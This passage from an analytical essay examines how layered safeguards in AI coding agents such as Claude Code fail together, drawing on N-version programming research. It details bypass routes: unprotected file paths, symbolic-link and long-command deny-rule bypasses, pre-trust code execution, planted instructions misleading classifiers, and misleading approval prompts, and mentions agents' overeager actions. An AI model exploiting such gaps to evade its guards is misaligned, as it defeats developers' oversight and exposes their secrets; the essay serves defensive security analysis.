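Shao and colleagues also describe a case that Kratos couldn't detect because it involved both Android's services and the system underneath them. An app could get the hardware address of the phone's network card from a system service, a command-line tool or a file. The service and the tool each required a permission, but the file required none. A coding agent can similarly reach a project's password file by several routes.

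According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, a deny rule in Claude Code against reading that file applies on only some routes. One route goes through an external tool server, a separate program that gives the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard.

| Route to the file | Deny rule against reading it | Sandbox, if switched on |
|---|---|---|
| File-reading tool | Covers it | Doesn't apply |
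| Built-in search tools | "Best-effort" | Doesn't apply |
| Shell command that names the file in a form the harness recognises | Covers it | Applies |
| Shell search of the whole folder, or a script that opens the file | Doesn't cover it | Applies |
| Tool on an external server | Doesn't cover it | Not on the list of tools it covers |

On the file-tool route, the rule also stops the ordinary editing and writing tools from touching the file, though its name doesn't suggest this. It doesn't stop the tool for editing notebooks (documents that mix text and code), which needs a separate rule.

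A developer who wants to keep Claude Code's search tools out of a folder might mistakenly write a deny rule that names the search tool and the folder. Claude Code accepts the rule, but the rule does not protect the folder, because the search tools follow only the rules for reading.

For shell commands, the harness has to work out from the text which file a command will read or write. The rule doesn't cover a particular form of command until someone writes the code to analyse it, and Anthropic has added this code gradually. Version 2.1.257 added a check on files that a command takes as redirected input, and version 2.1.269 added one on files written by `tee`, a program that copies output to a file. In Manual mode, the folder-wide shell search that escapes the rule also normally runs without a prompt, because Claude Code treats searching as read-only. If the sandbox is off and no hook is installed,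 nothing would protect the file from that search.

A rule in a settings file can deny an external tool or a whole server by name, but it can't block access to a particular file, because Claude Code skips any rule for an external tool that contains a condition in brackets. A deny rule given on the command line can match one of the tool's inputs. Without such a rule, a developer who has connected a server that reads files must block the tool entirely or rely on the approval prompt or the classifier. In Manual mode, the prompt won't appear if the developer has already allowed the tool.

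Anthropic recommends using the rule and the sandbox together, but they act in sequence only on shell commands that name the file. Only the sandbox applies to a script, and only the rule applies to the file tool. With the invented figures, adding a second guard to one of four separately checked routes lowers the chance of an open route from 18.5% to 14.5%. Adding a second guard to every route lowers it to about 1%. A developer can get closer to that by running the whole agent, with its external servers, in a container that doesn't hold the password file.

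The same problem arises with network access. A developer can limit Claude Code's web-fetching tool to certain domains, but Anthropic warns that the model can still reach any address through the shell if shell commands are allowed. In one case, Anthropic has extended a rule to a second route. Cowork sessions in the Claude desktop app run shell commands through a different tool from the one in Claude Code. A rule that denies Claude Code's whole shell tool also blocks the Cowork version, but a rule that allows shell commands doesn't apply to Cowork.

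## When separately written guards fail together

The figure of one installation in 400 for two guards in sequence assumes that a fault in one guard does not make a fault in the other more likely. The usual justification is that different people wrote the guards and are unlikely to have made the same mistake. Software engineers tested that assumption in the 1980s, when they were deciding how far to trust computers in aircraft, railways and nuclear reactors.

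They were interested in N-version programming, in which several people or teams each write a complete program from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. Some working systems already used a two-program form. Two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the Airbus A310's wings, and Swedish railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs disagreed. Many reliability calculations for such systems multiplied the programs' failure rates, which is correct only if the programs fail independently.

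### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, gave students a specification for a simple anti-missile program. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes and checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the conditions according to further inputs and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each test required 241 answers, including intermediate results, and one wrong answer counted as a failure.

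Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal. They could use reference books but not discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted a program once it had passed 200 random tests. They used a different set of 200 for each program, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random tests and compared the answers with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

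Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. The worst failed 9,656 tests, a little under 1%. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. Independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have done so in fewer than 130. Four programs failed together in 242 tests, and eight failed together in two tests.

Knight and Leveson compared the 1,255 joint failures with the number expected if failures were independent. The difference was 100.51 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

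About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame for the shared faults they examined. Students at both universities had misunderstood some geometry or computer arithmetic.

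Programs could also fail together without containing the same mistake. Knight and Leveson later reported that many of the joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs, but happened to affect the same inputs. A reviewer who finds nothing in common between the code of two guards therefore can't conclude that they will miss different actions.

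Voting still helped a good deal. A single program failed on 0.07% of tests on average, while a majority vote among three failed on 0.004%, which made failures roughly seventeen times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 0.0001% of tests, making failures several hundred times rarer. Results also varied a lot around these averages. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

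### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, whose group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had developed N-version programming, rejected the result, as did several of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise. The specification was only six pages, the acceptance test was small, and the students had worked without a prescribed development method. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In UCLA's own six-program study, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

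Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that UCLA had counted identical faults, whereas independence is about programs failing on the same input. The UCLA papers hadn't reported failure rates for the six programs, so nobody could tell whether they failed independently. The failure rates published for earlier UCLA experiments were much higher than those of the supposedly casual student programs, although one of those experiments may have used deliberately difficult tests. UCLA's longer, 64-page specification also told programmers which algorithms to use, which left them less room to differ.

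The critics also expect too much of better testing. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. They suggest, plausibly, that this is because test writers tend to overlook the same cases as programmers.

NASA sponsored a larger follow-up that used twenty programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, it reached the same conclusion as their own experiment. The programs failed on 0.6% of tests on average, and groups of three failed on 0.02%. Both Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, co-wrote the resulting paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

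The critics were right that an aircraft maker can't use student programs of a few hundred lines to predict how strongly the failures of its own programs will be linked. But Knight and Leveson had claimed only that failures weren't independent for the problem they tested. They advised against relying on independence in critical systems without more evidence, and the critics never produced a test in which it held.

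### Hard cases

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs can be expected to fail together even if the people who wrote them had no contact. The same argument applies to guards. Of all the programmers who might have written a certain guard, some share t(x) would have written one that misses a harmful action x. This share is close to zero for an obvious action, such as erasing the whole disk, but it may be large for an action that looks like ordinary work.

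Now take two of these programmers at random. Each one's guard misses x with probability t(x), so both miss it with probability t(x)². For this one action, the guards are independent. But nobody knows which harmful action will come next, so the chance that both guards miss it is the average of t² over all harmful actions, weighted by how often each occurs. An average of squares is larger than the square of the average, and the difference is the variance, which measures how much t varies from one action to another:

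E[t²] = E[t]² + Var(t)

Here E means the average. A designer who multiplies the two miss rates together gets E[t]², which is too low by Var(t). The variance is zero only if every action is equally hard to catch, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Suppose that 90% of harmful actions are easy to catch and 10% are hard, and that each guard has a 1% chance of missing an easy one and a 50% chance of missing a hard one. Each guard then misses 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9% of harmful actions on average. Multiplying the two guards' average miss rates gives 0.35% as the share that both miss. The correct figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 2.5%, which is about seven times as high.

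The guards fail together because the same actions tend to be hard for both. The second guard is most reliable on easier actions, which the first guard usually catches already. When the first guard misses an action, there is an 85% chance that it is a hard one, so the second guard's chance of missing it rises from 5.9% to about 43%.

Adding more guards of the same kind helps slowly:

| Guards from the same process | Harmful actions that all of them miss | Prediction if they were independent |
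|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.35% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.31% | 0.00007% |

It takes five guards to reach the failure rate you would calculate for two by multiplying their individual failure rates. If some actions defeat every guard that the process can produce, no number of guards will catch them. Eckhardt and Lee give a similar example for voting programs, also using hypothetical difficulties. A designer who assumed that the programs failed independently would order five to bring failures below one in a billion, but would need seventeen.

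They also found cases in which adding programs to a majority vote makes it less reliable, because most programmers get certain inputs wrong and the correct programs are outvoted. Guards in sequence don't have this problem as long as any one of them can refuse an action. An extra guard may then add little protection and raise more false alarms, but it won't let through anything the others would have stopped.

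The formula describes an average over all the pairs of guards a process might produce. A particular pair may do worse than average or much better, and could even have no misses in common. Knowing that the two guards were written separately doesn't help us predict whether they will do better or worse than average.

### Different methods

If the trouble comes from guards sharing the same hard cases, a better second guard is one that finds different cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, such as with different languages or testing procedures. If method A misses an action with probability tA and method B with probability tB, the chance that both miss is:

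E[tA tB] = E[tA] E[tB] + Cov(tA, tB)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if actions that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Because a covariance can be negative, unlike a variance, it can bring the rate of joint misses below what it would be if the guards failed independently.

In the example, each guard still finds 10% of harmful actions hard and misses 5.9% overall. All that changes is how far the two sets of hard actions overlap:

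| Overlap between the guards' hard actions | Harmful actions that both miss |
|---|---|
| All of them | 2.5% |
| Half of them | 1.3% |
| A tenth, as chance would produce | 0.35% |
| None | 0.11% |

Two guards with no hard actions in common miss 0.11% together. Doing better with guards from a single process would take seven of them. A maker with time to build one more guard should therefore care more about whether it works by a different method than about how many guards there already are.

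The new guard's quality still matters, though. Suppose it is unrelated to the old one but misses 45% of all harmful actions, whether they are easy or hard to catch. Together the two miss about 2.7%, slightly more than two good guards of the same kind would. Littlewood and colleagues make the general point that a diverse partner can be so much worse on average that a non-diverse pair would do better.

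They also saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real system. It appeared in one rather contrived experiment, but the data from Knight and Leveson's programs gave a positive value. So the 0.11% is possible, but a designer can't claim it just because the guards look different.

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) distinguishes three ways of seeking diversity. In separation, the designer keeps the parts and their developers apart and hopes that this is enough. In forced diversity, the designer makes the developers use different methods. In tailored diversity, the designer finds out what tends to get past one layer and chooses another layer that is strong against it.

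Having two teams write separate lists of dangerous commands would be an example of separation, but both teams would probably remember `rm -rf` and forget some rarer command. Requiring one team to use a list and the other a classifier would force some diversity. Adding a sandbox because a list can't show what a script will do tailors the second guard to a known weakness in the first.

Keeping developers apart also has a drawback. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. A coding agent could have the same problem if the people who write its permission rules never learn what the sandbox's developers have assumed.

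### When an attacker chooses the action

The 2.5% and 0.11% miss rates both depend on only a tenth of harmful actions being hard for a given guard. That may be true of accidents, but an attacker has no reason to send easy ones. If the attacker sends only actions that are hard for both guards, a pair from the same process misses 25% of them. If different actions are hard for each guard, the attacker can only send actions that are hard for one of them, and the pair misses 0.5%.

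Littlewood and Strigini applied the covariance formula to two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of an attack. They also criticized the usual tests, which report how many attacks a detector catches from some average mixture. Attackers control the mixture, so the average is a poor guide to how the detector will perform once they change it. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring each detector separately on each category of attack.

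Results by category also give an upper limit on how much two guards miss together. Within any category, the pair can't miss more than the better guard misses alone. In the example where the guards find different actions hard, one guard or the other misses only 1% in every category. The pair therefore misses at most 1% overall, even if nothing is known about how their failures are linked within a category. If both guards find the same actions hard, the same reasoning shows only that the pair misses at most 5.9%, which is no better than one guard. Each guard's average miss rate is 5.9% in both cases, so the average alone can't distinguish them.

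Some security engineers object to using probabilities to describe deliberate attacks. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the attacker's plan may be definite, but the defender doesn't know what it is or when the attack will come. That is reasonable, though it leaves the defender with numbers that are partly guesswork. Littlewood and Strigini say their equations are better for comparing designs than for predicting how many attacks will get through.

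Testing the guards together avoids the need to assume independence, but it takes many tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that about 4,600 consecutive tests without a failure are needed for 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and about 46,000 for less than once in 10,000. The tests also have to resemble real use, which is difficult to arrange if an attacker will choose the inputs. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for the far lower failure rates required of life-critical systems, no experiment could justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

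### Guards that are language models

Separately written guards are less independent when a language model writes them. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cheap generated code has led people to experiment again with writing many versions of one specification. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, ten versions from one model are ten programs drawn from a single process. They may look quite different and still fail on the same inputs.

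The same concern applies when the guard is a model, like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. A second classifier could use another company's model, but both might still fail on the same hard cases.

Anthropic found that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions. If a maker added a second classifier with the same catch rate and the two failed independently, about 3% of such actions would get past both. If both missed the same actions, 17% would still get through, and the second classifier would add only cost and delay. The maker couldn't distinguish these cases from each classifier's 83% score, and would have to run both on the same actions and count how many both miss.

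Giving the second classifier different information might help more than changing the model. Claude Code's classifier already works this way, because it doesn't receive the tool results that the agent does. A sandbox doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so it would stop an overeager deletion outside the project even if every model in the harness approved it. Inside the project, where the sandbox has to allow writing, a second model may still be worth having, even if it misses many of the same problems as the first.

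## Limits that separate guards share

Guards that work by different methods can still depend on the same things. A permission rule and a classifier both need time to run, and both depend on the harness to start them. Both may pass a doubtful case to the same user. A classifier may also read text that has already misled the agent. Any of these shared dependencies can weaken several guards at once, even if different people wrote them.

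### Processing time

One line of shell can join many commands, so Claude Code splits it into parts and checks each part against the deny rules. Liu and colleagues, citing the security firm Adversa, report that lines with more than 50 parts skipped this check. The harness showed the user one general approval prompt instead, because checking so many parts had frozen the interface.

According to SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit*, Adversa found the limit after Claude Code's source code leaked, then tested it. When a long command included a network request that a deny rule prohibited, the harness asked for permission instead of refusing.

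That left the decision to the user, who might have to read more than 50 commands to find the prohibited one. A long command was slow for the harness to check and hard for a person to review, so both guards had the same weakness. The sandbox wouldn't have had it if the user had switched it on, because the operating system restricts each process as it runs and doesn't need to read the command first.

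Anthropic could have made the harness refuse any command that was too long to check. This would have caused little disruption, since the model can split a long command and submit the pieces separately. SC Media reports that Anthropic already had an internal fix, which used the tree-sitter parser, but hadn't yet included it in public versions.

It is unclear when Anthropic fixed the flaw in the public versions. VPN Central's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* attributes the fix to version 2.1.90, from April 2026, and quotes the phrase "parse-fail fallback deny-rule degradation" from the release notes. But in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), that phrase appears in a list of fixes to the PowerShell tool, which runs commands in Microsoft's shell, while Adversa's finding concerned the code for Bash. The wording suggests that the PowerShell tool had a related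 weakness, in which a deny rule became less effective when the harness couldn't parse a command. The entries for versions 2.1.83 to 2.1.114 don't mention a limit on the number of parts in a command.

For a developer at the keyboard, the fault replaced a guaranteed refusal with a permission prompt. In an unattended run, the effect would have depended on the permission mode. "Don't ask" mode refuses anything that would need a prompt, so it should still have stopped the long command. Other modes may not have. In version 2.1.98, Anthropic fixed a fault that had let commands with several parts skip compulsory prompts in auto mode and in the mode that bypasses permissions. The changelog entry doesn't specify whether the prompt for long commands was one of them. If it was, a prohibited command could have run in bypass mode without being refused or triggering a prompt.

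In November 2026, Anthropic added an optional setting for calls that would otherwise wait for the user to answer a prompt. When it is on, the harness denies those calls and the agent continues.

Commands with several parts also got past some hooks that spring. A user can set a hook to run only on certain commands, such as those that use git, but until version 2.1.89 such a hook could fail to run if the git command came second in a line. Deny rules, hooks and compulsory prompts therefore all mishandled the same kind of input within a few weeks. Anthropic had built them as separate mechanisms, but each had to work out from one line of text which programs would run.

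Liu and colleagues argue more broadly that Claude Code's layers share limits on time and money, since the classifier needs a separate model call and the command checks add delay. In their one documented case, the long command weakened the rules, but they report no effect on the classifier, so the case doesn't show several layers failing together.

There is better evidence that different guards share the fallback used for commands with too many parts, which is to ask the user. Liu and colleagues found one path in the source code where a classifier has a limited time to approve a shell command. If it doesn't approve the command in time, the user gets the usual prompt. Anthropic also fixed a case in auto mode where the conversation had grown too long for the classifier to read, and the harness asked the user when the agent tried to start a subagent, a second agent that takes over part of the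 work.

### The user's attention

Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of prompts. Liu and colleagues conclude from this that approval fatigue makes prompts unreliable as the only safeguard. They may well be right, but the figure can't establish it.

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 prompts concern a harmful action. A careful user might refuse those ten and 60 harmless actions they didn't want, while a careless user might approve all ten and refuse 70 harmless actions. Both users approve 93% of prompts. That rate alone can't show whether users approved harmful actions unless more than 7% of prompts concerned such actions, which is unlikely in ordinary work.

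To measure carelessness, a researcher would need to know how often users approve harmful actions. They could plant test prompts that look dangerous but do nothing, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails. The 93% approval rate does show that prompts seldom change what happens, since users refuse only about one in 14.

The approval rate also depends on which prompts the harness shows. In April 2026, Anthropic removed needless prompts for several ordinary commands, including file listings that use wildcards and commands with a percent sign in a filename. Removing prompts that everyone approves lowers the approval rate, even if users read no more carefully.

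Sandboxing could greatly reduce the share of prompts that users approve. Liu and colleagues also cite an estimate from Anthropic that sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84%. Without a sandbox, users would approve 93 of 100 prompts. If the sandbox removed 84 of those 93, 16 prompts would remain and users would approve nine of them, or 56%.

According to Liu and colleagues, the rate of automatic approval in Anthropic's usage data rises from about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. They interpret this as gradual habituation. It could also mean that experienced users have learned which tasks are safe to run unattended, or that people who dislike prompts and turn them off are more likely to reach 750 sessions.

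If fatigue is real, it weakens the case for adding guards in sequence. A guard that prompts the user about harmless actions may make the user less careful with the next prompt, even if it comes from a different guard. Permission rules, a classifier that has blocked too often and a trust dialog all require the same person's attention, so adding a fourth source of prompts could reduce overall protection.

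A new permission prompt can quickly become a nuisance. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic added a check that asked the user before a web or shell call sent their account email address to the network. Six days later, it narrowed the check to one kind of shell command, which the harness now refuses without asking. Anthropic said it made the change so that other commands and scheduled runs would no longer stop at the prompt.

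Anthropic has also tried to make it easier for users to judge the actions they approve. Before version 2.1.113 of Claude Code, the transcript could show only the first line of a multi-line command if that line was a comment, so a harmless-looking comment could hide the rest. Since October 2026, Claude Code has not let users approve a call from its list of recently blocked calls unless they can read it in full, even if the only problem is a small terminal window. These changes help only users who still read commands before approving them.

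### Shared input

A classifier doesn't get tired, but text can mislead it. If it reads the same planted instruction as the agent, it may approve an action for the same bad reason.

Claude Code withholds tool results from its classifier for that reason, but both models still read other text, such as the project's instruction file. When the agent works in a stranger's repository, that file contains the stranger's instructions. Liu and colleagues add that more instructions can load when the agent reads files in a new folder, which might change the classifier's behaviour partway through a session. Hostile text can also influence the tool calls that the classifier sees, even if they don't quote it, because the agent writes them after reading everything, including the tool results.

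Withholding text can also hide relevant evidence from the classifier. If the agent proposes to run a script that came with the repository, the classifier receives the call but not what the agent read in the script. It has to assess the action partly by its name and purpose, which an attacker can make look routine.

The user's own messages are a safer source and a useful one. A user might write "don't push" early in a session, and a classifier can enforce that limit only if its input includes the message and it gives the message enough weight. Anthropic acknowledges that until version 2.1.90, auto mode didn't enforce such limits when it would otherwise have allowed the action.

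In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, reported that text planted in a code library could get malicious code past the automatic review in both Claude Code and Codex, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. Anthropic's published error rates don't cover this situation. The classifier's 83% catch rate is for overeager actions, which aren't designed to fool it, and the 5–6% success rate for repeated injection attacks is for the agent's model. The two rates therefore can't be multiplied to conclude that only about 1% of attacks would succeed (the 6% that get past the agent times the 17% that the classifier misses).

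That calculation treats the two failures as independent, and it takes the classifier's miss rate from a different problem. A planted instruction that the agent follows is more likely than average to make the resulting action look legitimate. The useful figure would be the share of actions the classifier catches when the agent has followed a planted instruction. A maker could measure it by collecting injections that succeed against the agent and passing the resulting actions to the classifier.

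Users can add their own reviewers. Liu and colleagues found that a hook in Claude Code can have a language model judge an event, or start an agent to verify it. But if the hook uses a model similar to the agent's and reads the same text, the second check may add little. A short program that checks only the destination of a network request would recognise fewer kinds of harm, but planted text couldn't cause it to make an exception.

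### Start-up order

A harness's guards can all fail at once if none of them has started. Two publicly listed security flaws, CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852, concern what Claude Code did when a developer opened a project.

In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) checked both flaws against the US National Vulnerability Database. The first, in versions before 1.0.111, allowed code from an untrusted project to run before the user accepted the trust dialog. The second allowed a malicious repository to extract data before the user confirmed trust, including Anthropic API keys, the secret codes that let a program use an Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed the second flaw in version 2.0.65.

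Liu and colleagues, who credit Check Point Research with finding both flaws, trace them to the order of start-up. The harness loaded extensions such as hooks and external tool servers, then showed the trust dialog, and only then began to enforce permissions. Until then, a developer's deny rules gave no protection, and the classifier couldn't help because the model hadn't proposed an action.

A container around the whole agent would have kept the project's code away from the rest of the developer's machine. It would have helped less against the second flaw, because the agent needs its API key, which would usually have to be inside the container.

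The two papers give different severity scores, both on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10:

| Flaw | Score in Liu and colleagues | Score in Rashidi |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536 (running code) | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-21852 (leaking data) | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Neither paper explains the difference. They may have taken their figures from different assessments, since the scoring system has several versions with different formulas, and the organisation that publishes a flaw and the national database can each score it. The difference hardly matters for the first flaw, but it moves the second from medium to high, since the high band starts at 7.0. A company that hurries only its high-severity updates might have left its developers exposed for longer if it used the lower score. Both assessments rate the first flaw as more severe than the second, which makes sense because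 an attacker who can run code can usually steal data as well.

Liu and colleagues say that Anthropic fixed both flaws within weeks of disclosure. But every feature that reads something from a project has to wait for the trust decision, and Anthropic keeps adding features. In October 2026, Anthropic changed one of Claude Code's review commands to check whether the user trusts the project before running git. A week later, it changed Claude Code so that an extra folder added to a session can register plugin sources only after the user has accepted that folder's own trust dialog. Anthropic doesn't describe either change as a security fix, but both require a trust decision before an action that previously didn't need one.

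### Counting the guards that must fail

Liu and colleagues conclude that how many independent layers must fail at once, and whether they share ways of failing, matters more than whether someone can bypass a single layer. The number of layers that must fail depends on the moment. With the start-up flaws, the project's code could run before any guard was active, so none had to fail, however many the developer had set up.

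The long command shows that the number of failures needed also depends on the settings. With the sandbox off and the harness in Manual mode, one mistaken approval by the user was enough. If a sandbox had been blocking the network address, it would have had to fail too. Bypassing a single layer can matter a great deal when no other layer covers the same route. In Manual mode, for example, a deny rule is the only layer protecting a password file from the file tool.

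Guards can also be partly independent. The user and the deny rules were both less reliable on very long commands, but a user might recognise a short, harmful command that no rule covers. Liu and colleagues are right to ask about shared failures, but a developer has to answer for each kind of action rather than give one number for the whole product. The answer has to include which guards are active and how often the second misses what the first has missed.

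A single permission system would have most of the same faults. It would also have to work out what a long command does, and if it ran out of time, the failure could affect every route. Its advantage is that its developers could decide once what happens at the limit and test that decision. It would still rely on the same user to answer its questions. Planted text could mislead it if it relied on a model, and if it followed only written rules, it couldn't judge whether the user wanted a particular folder deleted.

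The start-up flaws could also recur in a unified design if the permission system started too late or took its policy from the project. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of agents' actions and found that every enforcement mechanism in them depends on the policy author being honest. That is not a safe assumption when a stranger's repository supplies its own settings.

A unified design would have been more useful against another group of faults, in which one guard refused an action but the harness let another guard's decision override the refusal. Anthropic reports that until version 2.1.101, a hook that requested a prompt could override a deny rule, so the harness asked the user about an action that the rule prohibited. Until November 2026, an ask rule for an exact command could also override a broader deny rule if the user had set the ask rule for that session. In both cases a guard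 recognised the action correctly, but the harness combined the guards' decisions incorrectly. If a single component combined all the decisions and always gave denials precedence, its developers could test that rule directly.

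## When a guard checks something other than what runs

A deny rule can name the right file and override every approval, yet still fail to protect that file. Most guards check a description of an action, such as a file name, the text of a command or the version label of an add-on. The machine then acts on whatever that description resolves to. If the guard resolves it differently, the machine carries out a different action from the one the guard approved.

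### Links, commands and timing

A symbolic link is a file that holds the path of another file. A program that opens the link normally gets the other file. For example, a developer might keep a link called `latest.log` that points to today's log. On Tuesday, a rule against reading `tuesday.log` doesn't match a request for `latest.log`, even though both names open the same file. To apply the rule correctly, the guard has to follow the link before it compares names.

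Commands are difficult to check because the shell has its own rules for reading text. For example, `mkdir summer photos` creates two folders, `summer` and `photos`, while `mkdir "summer photos"` creates one. A guard that ignored the quotation marks would check the wrong names. A guard that works from the text also has to interpret variables, wildcards and much else exactly as the shell will.

A guard can also check the right thing too early, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Suppose an agent requests to read `notes.txt`, and a synchronisation program replaces the file with a colleague's newer version after the approval prompt appears but before the developer approves. The name is correct and there is no link, but the agent reads text that wasn't there when the prompt appeared. Links add to the problem because someone can point a link at a different file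 after the harness has checked where it leads.

A harness can narrow the gap by opening the file, checking which file it opened, and then using that open file instead of looking up the name again. This is harder when a person has to answer a prompt, because the answer may take a minute or an hour. The approval then has to apply to the file the harness found, and the harness has to confirm just before writing that the name still refers to that file.

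Rashidi compares this kind of race to the start-up flaw in Claude Code's trust dialog, but the two need different fixes. The harness only has to wait for the user's answer at start-up, while for a file it has to make sure that the result of its earlier check still holds.

### Two advisories about deny rules

Claude Code's deny rules have had at least two publicly listed flaws involving symbolic links. OSV's *Claude Code* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes the first, CVE-2025-59829. Versions below 1.0.120 didn't account for symbolic links when checking deny rules, so Claude Code could access a denied file if it could reach a link to it.

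CVE-2026-25724 followed four months later. GCVE's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026) gives almost the same description: before version 2.1.7, the agent could read a denied file through a symbolic link without triggering the deny rule. Installations that update automatically received both fixes.

The public record doesn't show whether the two flaws were in the same code, so we can't conclude that the first repair failed. Neither advisory names the tool or the part of the harness at fault, and the second doesn't mention the first. GitLab's *Claude Code has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026) lists every version before 2.1.7 as affected, including those with the earlier fix. If that range is accurate, some symbolic links still bypassed the deny rules after 1.0.120.

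The first repair may have missed a case on the same route, or it may not have covered another route, such as a search tool. A later change may also have undone it, although the list of affected versions would then be too broad. According to the second advisory, Claude Code failed to "strictly enforce" deny rules. This could mean that it already enforced them for some links, but the word "strictly" is weak evidence for that.

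In each of these cases, the developer's policy was correct. Rereading the settings file wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the fault was in how the harness matched a name to a file. A test using the file's ordinary name would also have passed. Only a test that used a link could have exposed the fault, and few developers would think to write one for their own settings.

The second flaw also has two very different severity scores. The maker's record gives it 2.3 out of 10 (low), while the US National Vulnerability Database gives it 7.5 (high). This time the record shows some of the reasons. The maker's score assumes that an attack needs certain conditions already in place and some passive involvement from the user, and that the leak is limited. The national database used an older version of the scoring system, assumed no user involvement, and rated the loss of confidentiality as high.

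The lower score reasonably reflects the flaw's need for a link within the agent's reach. But the higher rating for confidentiality is also reasonable, because people usually write deny rules for the files they most want to keep private. A developer who consulted only GitLab would have seen the 7.5. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, recorded no known exploitation when it assessed the flaw on the day of publication.

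### Six assistants and the wrong file name

Unlike a deny rule, an approval prompt depends on the user's attention, and the user can judge an action only by what the prompt shows. *GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz in July 2026, examined what six coding assistants did when a file in a project was really a link to a sensitive file outside it. All six had some version of a flaw that let a malicious repository make the agent change files elsewhere on the developer's machine, and in the worst case give an attacker control of the machine.

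According to Wiz, the model's reasoning in Claude Code described the supposed project settings as "actually a zsh configuration file", a file of commands that the developer's shell runs at start-up. The permission prompt left this out, so the developer saw only a request to edit the project's settings file. A harness shouldn't rely on the model to detect links anyway, because it can use the operating system to determine exactly where a link leads.

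| Assistant | What happened with the linked file | Maker's response by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asked first, but named the link | Rejected the report; current versions warn |
| Cursor | Asked first, but showed the link's path | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | Asked first, but showed the link's path | Fixed |
| Amazon Q Developer | Changed the file, then offered to undo it | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
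| Windsurf | Changed the file, then offered to accept or reject it | Acknowledged; no fix yet |
| Augment | Read and changed files without asking | Acknowledged; no fix yet |

The flaws in the table are of three kinds. Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity had a working prompt that gave the wrong path, so showing the resolved path would address the fault. Amazon Q and Windsurf wrote to the disk before the user could answer, so even an accurate prompt would have come too late. An undo button doesn't help if another program has already used the changed file. Augment had no prompt. Wiz therefore recommends that makers resolve links before showing a prompt, warn about any write outside the project, and never write before the user has agreed.

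The tools with a prompt seem somewhat safer than the others, although The Hacker News argued that they were no safer. A developer who reads a proposed change can sometimes see that its content doesn't belong in a settings file, and refuse it. Windsurf and Augment gave the developer no such opportunity. But a false name in the prompt makes refusal less likely, because the change looks like a routine edit to the project.

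The three makers that fixed the flaw did so between 83 and 98 days after Wiz reported it. Cursor's advisory credits a second security team as well as Wiz. The Hacker News notes that Adversa, the firm that found the limit on long commands in Claude Code, had published a similar combination of links and misleading approvals in May 2026. Adversa's list of six agents overlaps with Wiz's but adds GitHub Copilot and Grok Build. There was no sign in July that anyone had used Wiz's technique in a real attack.

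### Whose decision was it?

Anthropic told Wiz that the scenario was "outside our current threat model". The user had confirmed at the start of the session that they trusted the folder, and had then approved the edit. On this view, Claude Code did what the user had agreed to.

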